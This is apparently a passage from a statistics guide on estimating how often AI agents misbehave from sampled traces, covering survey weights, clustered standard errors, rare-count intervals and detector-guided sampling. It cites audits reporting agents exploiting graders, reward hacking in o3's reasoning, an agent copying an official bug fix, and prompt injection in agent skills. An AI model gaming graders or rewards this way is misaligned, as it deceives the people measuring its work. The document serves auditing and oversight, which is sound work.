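The sample wasn't meant to match the pool. Half of it was supposed to come from each marketplace, although skills.rest supplied 64.4% of the pool. Skills with scripts made up 40% of the sample but only 11.5% of the pool. Liu and colleagues divided each group's share of the pool by its share of the sample, which gave these weights:

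| | With scripts (0.29) | Without scripts (1.48) |
|---|---|---|
| skills.rest (1.29) | 0.37 | 1.91 |
| skillsmp.com (0.71) | 0.21 | 1.05 |

Each weight inside the table is the product of the two one-way weights beside it. Applying the weights reduced the vulnerability rate from 38.7% to 27.3%, which Liu and colleagues say aligns with the scanner's 26.1%.

Multiplying one-way weights is correct if scripts are equally common in both marketplaces, in the pool as well as in the sample. In the four-cell example this condition fails, and multiplying gives 3.7%, the same wrong answer as raking the quota sample. Liu and colleagues don't publish a table of scripts by marketplace, so readers can't check the condition directly. Before filtering, skills.rest had 1.28 scripts per skill and skillsmp.com had 1.32. That similarity is mildly reassuring, but filtering removed more than 90% of the scripts.

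Even a strong association between scripts and marketplace might not have changed the overall rate much. In the extreme case, if every skill with scripts in the pool came from skillsmp.com while the sample had equal shares from both marketplaces, the multiplied weights would misstate each of the four cells' shares by 7.4 percentage points. If scripts also raised the vulnerability rate by 20 points more in one marketplace than in the other, the overall rate would be off by about 1.5 points.

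More seriously, the sample also over-represented rare types of vulnerability. One is *prompt injection*, in which a skill contains instructions meant to manipulate the agent. The scanner found it in 209 of the 31,132 skills, or 0.7%. The sample of 1,218 skills contained 98 instances, so up to 8% of the skills in it may have been affected. Weights based on marketplace and scripts can't correct for this, because a skill was more likely to enter the sample if it was vulnerable.

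The full scan provides a check on the weighted result. It found vulnerabilities in 40.6% of skills with scripts and 24.2% of those without. At these rates, a sample in which 40% of skills had scripts would have a raw rate of 30.8%, so the extra skills with scripts explain less than 5 of the 12.6 percentage points between the sample's rate and the pool's.

It is therefore surprising that the weights removed nearly the whole gap. If the sample had the same 16-point difference between skills with and without scripts as the full scan, the script weights would have lowered the rate only to about 34%. The marketplace weights could have produced the rest of the drop only if the two marketplaces' vulnerability rates differed by about 47 points. The script weights could also have produced the whole drop by themselves if skills with scripts had a rate 40 points higher than the others in the sample.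 Perhaps the oversampled rare types mostly involved scripts, in which case the low weights for script skills would have removed much of the excess by luck.

The agreement between 27.3% and 26.1% is thus only weak evidence that the weights were right. The 26.1% is a better estimate of what the scanner would flag, because it covers every skill and needs no weights. Liu and colleagues could also have made each rare type flagged by the scanner its own stratum and given its skills correspondingly low weights.

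Another weighted figure in the paper can't be correct as described. Liu and colleagues tested the scanner on 200 skills that people had labeled, weighting every vulnerable skill by 0.83 and every harmless one by 1.08. They report that this raised the scanner's recall, the share of vulnerable skills it detects, from 82.5% to 83.8%. But recall depends only on the vulnerable skills, and since they all had the same weight, the weight cancels out.

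### Using a model instead of weights

Some analysts argue that weights are unnecessary if a statistical model includes the variables that determined the sample, and they are partly right. If an auditor draws traces at random within each combination of domain and outcome, a model with a separate rate for each combination will estimate those rates without bias and without weights, which is enough to compare failures with successes.

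Getting the pool's rate from the model requires averaging its predictions over the whole pool. In the four-cell example, the model would predict rates of 1%, 10%, 2% and 30%. Averaging these over the 400 sampled traces gives 10.75%, the same error as before. Averaging them over all 10,000 runs gives 4.4%, but this requires knowing the number of pool runs in each cell, which is the information the weights contain.

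Lee shows that, for linear regression, the model's estimate for the population exactly equals a weighted average of the observed outcomes, with weights that depend on the population's cell counts. For logistic regression, which is more common for yes-or-no outcomes, the equivalence holds only approximately, for small changes in the data.

The implied weights can be negative if the model is too simple. Suppose the auditor fits a linear regression in which failure has the same effect in both domains. It predicts that coding successes misbehave −3.75% of the time and estimates the pool's rate at 1.7%. In the equivalent weighted average, each web failure in the sample counts as −8 runs. A logistic regression with the same simplification gives a much better estimate, 4.2%, but an auditor who didn't know the true rate would have trouble telling which estimate to trust.

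The model must also include everything that affected selection. If the auditor capped the number of traces per task, a model that includes only domain and outcome would still underweight the tasks with the most runs.

Models have an advantage when cells are small because they can combine information from similar cells. Datta and Polson tested a Bayesian estimate that ignores inclusion probabilities and is close to the raw percentage. It had a smaller mean squared error than either weighted estimator when selection was unrelated to the outcome. When units with higher rates were more likely to be selected, it was biased upward, by about 5 percentage points according to their formula, in a simulation where the true rate was 50%. An auditor who oversamples failures because they contain more misbehavior deliberately creates this second situation.

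An auditor can also use a model and weights together. The *difference estimator* starts with the model's average prediction for the whole pool and adds the weighted average of its errors on the sampled traces:

$$\hat r_{D} = \frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i + \sum_{i \in s} \frac{y_i - m_i}{\pi_i}\right],$$

where $m_i$ is the model's prediction for run $i$. Dagdoug and Haziza show that this is unbiased even if the model is wrong, provided the predictions don't depend on which runs were sampled. A good model makes the errors small and the estimate more precise. The same estimator appears in recent machine-learning work such as *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (2026).

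In the four-cell example, the poor linear model predicts an average of 1.74%. Its weighted errors average 2.66 percentage points, and adding the two gives 4.4%.

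## How uncertain a weighted rate is

Weighting makes an estimate right on average, but an auditor draws only one sample, and its rate will usually be too high or too low. The *standard error* measures the typical size of this error, as the standard deviation of the estimate over all the samples the same design could have produced. A 95% *confidence interval* is a range computed by a method that captures the true rate in 95% of samples. When the sample contains plenty of cases, the interval runs from about 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it. Both measures cover only error from random sampling, not mistakes by the judge.

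### Adding up the strata

When an auditor samples each stratum separately, the variance of the weighted rate (the square of its standard error) is very nearly

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat r) = \sum_h W_h^2 \left(1 - \frac{n_h}{N_h}\right) \frac{r_h(1-r_h)}{n_h},$$

where stratum $h$ has $N_h$ runs, a share $W_h$ of the pool and a misbehavior rate of $r_h$, and the auditor reads $n_h$ of its traces. The last factor is the ordinary variance of a percentage from $n_h$ random draws. The factor in brackets is the *finite-population correction*. It falls to zero as the auditor reads the whole stratum, because nothing is then left to chance. The calculations below leave it out unless they mention it, which makes the standard errors slightly too large.

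The four-cell pool has 10,000 runs and a true rate of 4.4%, and the auditor reads 100 traces from each cell.

| Cell | Share of the pool | True rate | Standard error of the cell's rate | Share of the total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding successes | 72% | 1% | 1.0 points | 58% |
| Coding failures | 18% | 10% | 3.0 points | 33% |
| Web successes | 4% | 2% | 1.4 points | 0.4% |
| Web failures | 6% | 30% | 4.6 points | 9% |

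The weighted rate has a standard error of 0.94 percentage points, compared with 1.03 points for a simple random sample of 400 traces. The quota sample is therefore slightly more precise, despite being lopsided. If it contained the expected number of cases in each cell, the interval would be about 2.6% to 6.2%.

An auditor who ignored the weights and treated the 400 traces as a simple random sample would report the raw rate of 10.75%, with an interval of 7.7% to 13.8%. The true rate is far outside that interval. Reading 200 traces per cell would narrow the interval to 8.6% to 12.9% but leave the estimate just as biased.

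Coding successes contribute most of the variance because they make up most of the pool. If the auditor cared only about the pool's rate, the best way to divide 400 traces would be to make each $n_h$ proportional to $W_h\sqrt{r_h(1-r_h)}$. That gives about 181 coding successes, 136 coding failures, 14 web successes and 69 web failures, with a standard error of 0.79 points. But the auditor would need a rough idea of each cell's rate beforehand, and 14 web successes are too few to describe how agents behave in that cell.

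In a real audit the true rates are unknown, so the auditor puts the sample's rates into the formula. This can go wrong when a large stratum has few cases, because the samples that underestimate the rate also have the smallest estimated standard errors. The 100 sampled coding successes contain one case on average, but more than a third of samples contain none. If the other cells matched their expected counts, a sample with no cases among the coding successes would give a rate of 3.7% and a standard error of only 0.61 points.

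### Kish's effective sample size

The *design effect* is the variance of an estimate under the actual design divided by its variance under simple random sampling with the same number of traces. Dividing the number of traces by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the size of the simple random sample that would be equally precise. For the weighted rate in the four-cell example, the design effect is 0.84 and the effective sample size is about 476.

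The statistician Leslie Kish devised a shortcut that needs only the weights. Applied to the design weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$ of $n$ traces, the formula in *weightflow* (2026), which describes software for survey weighting, gives an effective sample size of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_n)^2}{w_1^2 + w_2^2 + \dots + w_n^2}.$$

The design effect is $n$ divided by this figure. Equal weights give a design effect of 1, and the effective sample shrinks as the weights vary more. In the four-cell example, the weights are 72, 18, 4 and 6, each applied to 100 traces. Their sum is 10,000 and the sum of their squares is 556,000, so Kish's formula gives an effective sample size of 180. This wrongly suggests that the quotas wasted more than half of the reading, and implies a standard error of 1.53 points instead of 0.94.

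Kish's formula assumes that the weights are unrelated to the outcome. *balance* (2023), a paper on a Python package for correcting biased samples, calls such weights "haphazard weights". An auditor who sets quotas by outcome and domain usually does so because misbehavior differs between the groups, so the weights are related to the outcome. Here the traces with a weight of 72 come from a cell where 99% of runs are clean. The rate in that cell varies little from sample to sample, so multiplying it by a large weight adds less uncertainty than the formula predicts.

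If the same auditor looked for a second behavior that occurred in 4.4% of the runs in every cell, Kish's formula would be right for that behavior. The 400 traces would estimate its rate as precisely as 180 random traces would, and the original behavior's rate as precisely as 476 would. An audit that covers several behaviors therefore has a separate effective sample size for each one.

Kish's figure is still useful for planning, because an auditor can calculate it before reading any traces. *Power and Sample Size for Marginal Structural Models* (2020) counts this independence from the outcome as an advantage. Once the auditor has read the traces, the stratified formula is better.

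### Five traces that stand for 600 runs

Kish's formula can also understate uncertainty, as in the example of a cap of five traces per task. The auditor reads 205 traces, five from each of 41 tasks. One task has 600 of the pool's 1,000 runs and a misbehavior rate of 30%. The raw rate averages 1.7%, compared with 18.4% for the pool.

Weighting corrects the bias by giving each trace from the large task a weight of 120 and every other trace a weight of 2. The estimate then depends almost entirely on how many of the large task's five traces happen to show the misbehavior. The table uses the other tasks' expected contribution of 0.4 points.

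| Cases among the five traces | Chance | Weighted rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 36% | 12.4% |
| 2 | 31% | 24.4% |
| 3 | 13% | 36.4% |
| 4 or 5 | 3% | 48.4% or 60.4% |

These estimates average 18.4%, as they should, but no single sample can produce an estimate close to that. The standard error is 12.3 points, compared with 2.7 points for a simple random sample of 205 traces.

Kish's formula gives an effective sample size of 14. The actual figure is lower, about 10, because the heavily weighted traces come from the task where behavior varies most from run to run.

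The raw rate typically misses the pool's rate by about 17 points, compared with 12 for the weighted rate, so neither is much use. The raw rate would still look far more trustworthy, because its standard error is only 0.85 points. Weighting can undo the bias of a cap, but it can't recover the precision lost by reading fewer traces. If the auditor had read 100 traces of the large task instead of five, the weighted rate's standard error would have been less than 3 points.

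### Several traces from each sampled task

With a cap, the auditor reads at least one trace from every task. The auditor may instead pick some of the tasks at random and read several traces from each, which saves time because there are fewer tasks to learn. Chance then also determines which tasks enter the sample. If runs of the same task tend to behave alike, a second trace from a task adds less information than a trace from a new task.

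The *intraclass correlation*, $\rho$, measures how alike traces from the same task are. It is the share of total variance that comes from differences between tasks. If every task has the same misbehavior rate, $\rho$ is 0. If the agent always misbehaves on some tasks and never on the others, $\rho$ is 1.

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, split the variance of an average score into a part from the choice of tasks and a part from the randomness of runs. For $a$ tasks with $m$ runs each, it is

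$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat r) = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{a} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{am},$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between tasks and $\sigma_w^2$ the variance within them. Since $\rho = \sigma_b^2/(\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2)$, this is the same as

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat r) = \frac{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2}{am}\,\bigl[1+(m-1)\rho\bigr].$$

The fraction in front is the variance that $am$ independent runs would have, so the design effect is $1+(m-1)\rho$. With 300 traces, five per task, and $\rho$ of 0.4, the design effect is 2.6 and the effective sample size is about 115. The table shows other ways to allocate the same 300 traces.

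| Traces per task | Tasks | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 1.0 | 300 |
| 2 | 150 | 1.4 | 214 |
| 5 | 60 | 2.6 | 115 |
| 10 | 30 | 4.6 | 65 |
| 30 | 10 | 12.6 | 24 |

Reading more traces from the same tasks soon stops helping. The effective sample size from 60 tasks can't exceed 60/0.4 = 150, however many traces the auditor reads. Mustahsan and colleagues likewise recommend spending a fixed budget on as many tasks as possible.

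A $\rho$ of 0.4 is within the range they measured. They ran agents up to 64 times per question on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and FRAMES, which tests finding and combining facts from documents. The correlations were 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA and 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES. These correlations are for whether the agent answered correctly, so they are only a rough guide to misbehavior.

The paper's own formula for confidence intervals divides by the total number of runs, which treats them as independent. The hardest level of GAIA has 26 questions, and GPT-4o with search got 6.6% of its attempts right, with a $\rho$ of 0.30. With 64 runs per question, the formula gives a standard error of 0.6 percentage points. Allowing for the correlation between runs of the same question raises it to 2.7.

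Real samples often have unequal weights and uneven numbers of traces per task, which the simple design effect doesn't cover. The general method adds up the errors within each task before squaring them. For each sampled task $t$ in stratum $h$, the auditor calculates

$$z_{ht} = \frac{\sum_{i \in t} w_i\,(y_i - \hat r)}{\sum_{i \in s} w_i},$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if trace $i$ shows the misbehavior and 0 otherwise. If a task's runs behave independently, its positive and negative terms mostly cancel. If they all misbehave together, the terms pile up. With $a_h$ sampled tasks in stratum $h$, and $\bar z_h$ as the average of their $z_{ht}$, the estimated variance is

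$$\hat V = \sum_h (1-f_h)\,\frac{a_h}{a_h-1}\sum_t (z_{ht}-\bar z_h)^2.$$

This is the standard formula for stratified cluster samples, given in *Design-Based Variance Estimation for Modern Heterogeneity-Robust Difference-in-Differences Estimators* (Gerber, 2026), a paper on evaluating policies with survey data. Here $f_h$ is the share of the stratum's tasks that the auditor sampled. Every stratum needs at least two sampled tasks, because the auditor can't estimate how much tasks differ from only one. The auditor should also replace the multiplier of 1.96 with a larger one from the $t$ distribution, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of tasks minus the number of strata.

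The correction for $f_h$ can mislead an auditor who reads only some of each task's traces. If every task is in the sample, $f_h$ is 1 and the formula gives a variance of zero, even though chance still determined which traces the auditor read. Gerber notes that omitting the correction is conservative. When every task is in the sample, as under a cap, the auditor can instead treat each task as a stratum and use the earlier formula.

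Ignoring clusters can make a rate seem more certain than it is. In Gerber's simulations, 95% confidence intervals that ignored both weights and clusters contained the true value as rarely as 34% of the time. Using both raised this to nearly 95%, and also accounting for strata added only a little precision. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports that clustered standard errors on ordinary language-model tests were up to three times the naive ones. The largest difference was on DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage.

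### Resampling whole tasks

The *bootstrap* gives a similar answer by simulation. Within each stratum, a program draws tasks at random from the sampled ones until it has as many as the original sample. It draws with replacement, so a task can appear more than once or not at all. It keeps all the traces of each drawn task, with their weights, and recalculates the weighted rate. The program repeats this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

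All runs of a task must belong to the same stratum. Strata based on domain usually meet this condition, but strata based on outcome don't, since one task can have both successes and failures. Resampling successes and failures separately would break the connection between runs of the same task. The program should instead draw whole tasks, with all their successes and failures. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages but allows for it when the sampling scheme or the estimator is complicated, which is often true of audits.

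*DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used this method on an expert review of agent reports. The agents worked on industrial quality projects in which a failed check can mean that they should stop or change course. In one project, for example, inspectors can't agree on which circuit boards are defective, so an agent shouldn't draw conclusions from the recorded defect rate. Experts reviewed 40 decisions of this kind out of 566 that the agents had reached, and found that 18 of the 40 reports relied on the invalid evidence anyway.

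Peng and colleagues sampled the decisions separately by the reason for stopping and by the automatic scorer's verdict, so each sampled decision represented between 9 and about 16 others. These weights are so similar that the effective sample size, by Kish's formula, is 39 of 40. The weighted rate was 47%.

The 40 decisions came from only 12 project designs, or cases, and resampling whole cases gave an interval of 31% to 61%. The interval is wide mostly because there are just 40 decisions. Treating them as independent would give nearly the same interval, about 31% to 62%, because with only three or four decisions per case, correlation within cases could add little to the width.

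Resampling cases changed the interval much more for a larger count from the same benchmark. The automatic scorer graded all 676 decisions of this kind by 13 agents across 15 cases, and scored the agents as taking the right route in 19%. If the decisions were independent, the interval would be 16% to 22%. Resampling cases gave 8% to 30%, so the estimate was only about as precise as one from 50 independent decisions.

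The bootstrap is less reliable with few clusters, because its resamples can't contain more variety than the sampled clusters do. Peng and colleagues checked this in a simulation modeled on their data. With 12 cases, the 95% bootstrap interval contained the true rate only 91% of the time. An interval based on the clustered standard error and the $t$ distribution contained it 93% to 95% of the time. For the 47% rate, this second interval was wider, running from 30% to 64%.

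Uncertainty is even harder to estimate when one task dominates the pool. If we resampled the 41 tasks in the capped example, about 36% of the resamples would leave out the 600-run task and give a rate near 1%. No formula can reliably estimate how often such tasks occur from a sample that contains just one.

### The pool and tasks outside it

*SWE-Marathon* audited all 1,300 of its runs and found at least one attempt to exploit the grader in 13.8% of them. The audit left no run out, so the standard error from sampling is zero for those runs. A lot of uncertainty can still remain, because the judge may have labeled some runs wrongly.

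A company deciding whether to give similar agents new work needs to know the rate on new tasks, and for that the 20 tasks matter more than the 1,300 runs. Only ten of the tasks had a run that submitted a clear bypass, and another set of 20 could easily have had a different rate.

*SWE-Marathon* calculates its error bars with the formula for independent trials, which gives a standard error of 1.0 points for the 13.8% rate. This overstates the uncertainty about the rate in the pool itself, where the sampling error is zero. For the rate on new tasks, the standard error is too small because the formula doesn't account for the similarity between runs of the same task.

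The benchmark's analysis of 526 failed runs, 15.4% of which involved gaming, includes counts for each of its ten tasks, which allow a rough estimate of the uncertainty. The standard error clustered by task is 4.6 points, compared with 1.6 if the runs were independent. The 95% interval for similar tasks is then about 5% to 26%, rather than the 12% to 19% that assuming independence would give.

These figures imply a $\rho$ of about 0.13, well below the correlations that Mustahsan and colleagues found for correct answers. But most tasks have more than 50 failures, so even this weak correlation means the 526 failures provide only about as much information as 60 independent ones. If the same $\rho$ applied to all 1,300 runs, the 13.8% rate would have a standard error of 2.9 points and an interval for new tasks of about 8% to 20%.

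If an auditor draws 300 runs at random from the whole pool, the ordinary formula for a simple random sample gives the right standard error for the pool's rate, even if runs of the same task are very similar. The design effect for clustering applies if the auditor sampled tasks first or wants to generalize to tasks outside the pool.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from *generalized accuracy*, which is performance across a broader population of similar questions. The equivalents for misbehavior would be the pool's rate and the expected rate on new tasks.

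An interval for new tasks also depends on treating the questions in a test as random draws from what Miller calls a hypothetical, infinite "super-population", an assumption that nobody can check. The tasks in *SWE-Marathon* came from 11 contributors, and the benchmark's makers selected them for difficulty, realism and resistance to shortcuts. The interval of 8% to 20% therefore describes tasks that might be chosen in the same way, with the same mix of agents. The mix matters because the share of runs with a submitted bypass ranged from zero for MiniMax M2.7 to 26% for GPT-5.5.

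Comparisons between agents can be more precise than the individual rates if the agents attempted the same tasks. A task that tempts one agent to cheat may well tempt another, so part of the luck in choosing tasks affects both agents alike and cancels out of the difference. Miller gives the standard error of the difference as

$$\sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\,SE_A\,SE_B\,c},$$

where $c$ is the correlation between the two agents' results. If both agents have a standard error of 3 points and $c$ is 0.5, the difference has a standard error of 3.0 points instead of the 4.2 it would have with separate sets of tasks.

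### Rare cases and zero counts

The usual interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate requires the estimate to follow a roughly normal, bell-shaped distribution, which it doesn't when cases are rare. If 2 of 300 independent traces show the misbehavior, the interval runs from −0.3% to 1.6%. *Two-Sided Coverage Intervals for Small Proportions Based on Survey Data* (Kott, Andersson and Nerman, 2001) calls the negative limit perverse. The upper limit is also too low, but that error is harder to notice. If no traces show the misbehavior, the interval runs from 0% to 0%.

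A well-known rule of thumb is that a normal interval requires about 60 cases in a sample of 600 when the rate is 10%, and 70 cases in a sample of 1,400 when it is 5%. Ashley, Lee and Barden reproduce the rule in *Confidence Intervals for Proportion Estimates in Complex Samples for Performance Audits*. They are statisticians at the US Government Accountability Office, whose auditors often deal with rates close to zero.

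*Exact* intervals use the binomial distribution, which gives the chance of each possible number of cases in independent draws, instead of the normal approximation. The upper limit is the highest rate at which a sample would still have a 2.5% chance of containing as few cases as observed, or fewer. The lower limit is the lowest rate at which it would have a 2.5% chance of containing as many cases as observed, or more. For 2 cases in 300, the 95% interval is about 0.1% to 2.4%.

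Weighted and clustered samples don't follow the binomial distribution. In *Confidence intervals for proportions with small expected number of positive counts*, Korn and Graubard (1998) proposed a simple adjustment. Following the version that Ashley and colleagues use, the auditor first estimates the variance $\hat V$ with the formula that fits the design and calculates an effective sample size,

$$n^* = \frac{\hat r(1-\hat r)}{\hat V}\left(\frac{t_{n-1}}{t_d}\right)^2.$$

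The ratio of $t$ values lowers $n^*$ when there are few clusters. Here $d$ is the number of clusters minus the number of strata. The auditor then calculates the exact interval as if they had found $n^*\hat r$ cases in $n^*$ independent traces. To be cautious, Ashley and colleagues cap $n^*$ at the actual number of traces.

In the four-cell example, each trace counts as its own cluster, so $n^*$ is 400. The adjusted interval is 2.6% to 6.9%, compared with 2.6% to 6.2% from the normal approximation. An alternative, the *Wilson* interval, also avoids negative limits. It calculates the standard error at each candidate value of the true rate instead of at the observed rate. *A note on Wilson coverage intervals for proportions estimated from complex samples* extends it to survey data with an effective sample size.

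An audit that finds no cases still puts an upper bound on the rate. If the true rate is $r$, the chance of finding no cases in $n$ independent traces is $(1-r)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives a one-sided 95% bound of $1-0.05^{1/n}$, or roughly $3/n$. For 0 cases in 300 traces, the bound is 1.0%.

If the 300 traces came from 60 sampled tasks, five from each, and $\rho$ is 0.4, the effective sample size is 115 and the bound rises to 2.6%. With the lower correlation of 0.13 from *SWE-Marathon*, the bound would be 1.5%. To lower the bound to 1% when $\rho$ is 0.4, the auditor would have to find no cases in 780 traces at five per task, or in 300 traces from 300 different tasks.

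We can't estimate $\rho$ from a sample with no cases. Every task looks the same, so the estimated variance is zero and $n^*$ is undefined. Korn and Graubard's method then uses the actual number of traces, which gives 1.0% again.

Ashley and colleagues quote Korn and Graubard's own warning about this. Suppose a population consists of clusters of 100 units. Every unit is positive in 10% of the clusters, and no unit is positive in the rest. Someone who samples 10 clusters and reads all 1,000 units has a 35% chance of finding no positives. The method would then give an upper bound of 0.3%, although the true rate is 10%. Since the units in a cluster are identical, the effective sample size is 10, which gives a bound of 26%.

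An auditor with a zero count therefore has to take $\rho$ from elsewhere, such as an earlier audit or a related behavior that did occur in the same traces. Trying several values is safer, because rare misbehavior can be very concentrated. The four confirmed cases in the Occamy-1.0 audit, for example, all came from one task.

Unequal weights also weaken the evidence from a zero count. If the four-cell design found no cases in 400 traces, the overall rate could still be as high as 2.1%, compared with a bound of 0.7% if the weights were ignored. Coding successes make up 72% of the pool but only 100 of the traces, and finding no cases in 100 traces is consistent with a rate of up to 3.0% in that cell. In the capped sample, finding no cases in 205 traces would still allow an overall rate of 27%, because only five of those traces represent 60% of the pool.

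When Peng and colleagues applied a more lenient scoring rule to 20 decisions where the agent should have continued, all 20 counted as correct. The bootstrap therefore gave an interval with no width, which is the same problem at the other end of the scale. Peng and colleagues reported the count instead of a rate and gave an exact lower bound of 86%, noting that it ignores clustering.

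## Detector-guided samples and judges that err

When misbehavior is rare, an auditor who reads a random sample spends most of the time on clean traces. At a rate of 2%, 400 random traces contain only eight cases on average. *Two-phase sampling* can find many more. First, a detector, such as a keyword search or a cheap language model, scores every run in the pool. Reviewers then read many of the flagged traces and some of the unflagged ones. The flagged and unflagged runs form two strata, which the auditor weights like any other strata.

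Suppose a pool of 10,000 runs contains 200 cases of misbehavior. The detector flags 500 runs, including 160 of the cases. The other 40 are among the 9,500 unflagged runs. If reviewers read 200 traces from each group, they will find about 65 cases on average, eight times as many as in a random sample of 400.

Nearly all of those cases are in the flagged group, but the unflagged group contributes 87% of the variance in the estimated rate. Each flagged trace stands for 2.5 runs and each unflagged trace for 47.5, so a single case among the unflagged traces adds almost half a percentage point to the estimate. Reviewers have a 43% chance of finding no such case, which makes the estimate about 1.6% instead of 2%. Even so, the standard error is 0.47 points, compared with 0.70 for a random sample of 400.

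METR reviewed a much smaller sample of this kind in 2025 to test whether a classifier could recognize reward hacking in the reasoning of OpenAI's o3. OpenAI ran the classifier on 2,752 of METR's past queries to the model, then shared the 15 with the highest scores and 10 drawn at random from the rest. METR confirmed that the classifier had correctly identified reasoning about reward hacking. It did not use the sample to calculate a rate.

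Ten random queries would have been too few for that, because each represents about 274 queries. If all 15 top-scoring queries involved reward hacking and none of the ten did, the estimated rate would be 0.5%. If one of the ten did, the estimate would rise to 10.5%. Even if none did, the 95% upper bound on the overall rate would be about 26%.

Leaving out the unflagged traces would avoid these swings, but only by assuming that the detector misses nothing. METR had evidence against this assumption from another comparison, in which it searched runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with an automatic monitor and with a check of unusually high scores. Both methods found the same two cases of reward hacking, the monitor found two more, and the score check found one that the monitor had missed.

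### Dividing the reading

The best split for estimating the pool's rate, called *Neyman allocation*, is again proportional to $W_h\sqrt{r_h(1-r_h)}$. In the 10,000-run pool, that means reading 110 flagged and 290 unflagged traces.

| Flagged traces read | Unflagged traces read | Expected cases | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 380 | 8 | 0.61 points |
| 110 | 290 | 36 | 0.42 points |
| 200 | 200 | 65 | 0.47 points |
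| 380 | 20 | 122 | 1.38 points |

The last row has the most cases but the worst estimate, with twice the standard error of a simple random sample. An auditor who wants examples to study might still choose it. The rule also depends on the misbehavior rate among unflagged runs, which the auditor usually knows least about. Assuming a rate somewhat above the best guess is safer, because reading too few unflagged traces reduces precision far more than reading too many.

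### Sampling in proportion to a score

A detector that gives each run a graded score allows a finer division than flagged and unflagged. The auditor can make a run's chance of selection proportional to its score $s_i$, so that on each draw run $i$ has the probability $p_i = s_i/\sum_j s_j$. If the auditor makes $n$ draws and returns each run to the pool before the next draw, the *Hansen-Hurwitz* estimate of the per-run rate is

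$$\hat r_{HH} = \frac{1}{nN}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{y_k}{p_k},$$

where $y_k$ and $p_k$ belong to the run picked on draw $k$. The average of $y_k/p_k$ over all possible draws is $\sum_i p_i\,(y_i/p_i) = M$, the number of misbehaving runs, so the estimate averages $M/N$. It resembles the Horvitz-Thompson estimate but uses the chance of selection per draw, and a run counts again each time it is drawn.

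Suppose the scores of 10,000 runs add up to 500 and the auditor makes 400 draws. A drawn run with a score of 0.9 stands for 1.4 runs, while one with a score of 0.01 stands for 125. A run with a score of zero could never be drawn, so the auditor should add a small constant to every score.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind at Pinterest, which estimates the share of views that go to content violating a policy. An item's chance of selection is proportional to its views multiplied by its risk score plus a small constant. The estimator, a ratio like Hájek's, divides the weighted views of violating items by the weighted views of all sampled items. In three policy areas, the share of violations in the sample was 6 to 11.4 times as high with the risk score as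 with sampling by views alone.

Favoring high-scoring items too strongly makes the estimate less precise. Dobi and colleagues simulated drawing 10,000 items from 300,000, of which about 0.5% were violations. Using the detector's score to set the sampling probabilities narrowed the confidence interval by 46%, and squaring the score first narrowed it by about another 15%. Raising the score to the fourth power increased violations to a fifth of the sample, but made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score. Low-scoring items were then so unlikely to be drawn that the few in the sample had very large weights.

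A poor detector also makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. When Dobi and colleagues made the simulated scores much less informative, the interval became 63% wider, while the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true rate. The weights correct for any uneven sampling the detector causes, provided the reviewers' labels are right.

Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere*, reuse Pinterest's labeled samples to estimate violation rates for groups of users in experiments. They divide the range of scores into buckets and estimate the violation rate in each. A group's estimated rate is the average of the bucket rates, weighted by the share of the group's views in each bucket. In about 300 comparisons with direct labeling, the method's 95% interval contained the direct estimate 92% of the time.

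An auditor could estimate a new agent's misbehavior rate in the same way, from detector scores alone. This assumes that a given score implies the same chance of misbehavior for every agent. Xu and colleagues warn that the assumption can fail between types of content. For example, pictures of art and of home decor with the same score may differ in how often they are AI-generated.

### Checking scanners against people

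Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, used two-phase sampling to measure how often a language model misreads traces. The researchers, some of them at AISI, wrote prompts, called scanners, for detecting four kinds of flaw in a benchmark. These are flaws in the tests rather than misbehavior by agents, but the two can overlap. In one trace, an agent searching the project's history found the official fix for a bug and copied it, comments included.

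The scanners graded each trace from 0 to 3, and a grade of 2 or more counted as a flag. For each benchmark, Mohl and colleagues aimed to have people review 25 flagged and 25 unflagged traces. They weighted every reviewed trace by the number of traces it represented, then calculated each scanner's *sensitivity*, the share of real cases it flags, and its *specificity*, the share of clean traces it leaves unflagged.

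| Flaw | GPT-5.4 sensitivity | GPT-5.4 specificity | Claude Sonnet 4.6 sensitivity | Claude Sonnet 4.6 specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent can see the answer | 70% | 84% | 42% | 95% |
| Ambiguous answer format | 25% | 97% | 45% | 89% |
| Task can be passed by guessing | 93% | 86% | 44% | 94% |
| Broken tools | 74% | 89% | 17% | 92% |

Weighting changed the accuracy figures substantially. In the reviewed traces, the GPT-5.4 scanner for ambiguous formats flagged 14 of 20 real cases, or 70%, but its weighted sensitivity was only 25%. The six cases it missed were among the unflagged traces, each of which represented many more traces than a flagged one did. For visible answers, the same model had a raw sensitivity of 84% and a raw specificity of 70%. After weighting, sensitivity was 70% and specificity was 84%.

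These estimates are rough. Mohl and colleagues wanted 100 confirmed cases of each flaw but found between 10 and 62. For broken tools, the 95% interval for GPT-5.4's sensitivity runs from 42% to 100%. The human reviewers could see the scanners' output, which may have biased them toward agreeing with it.

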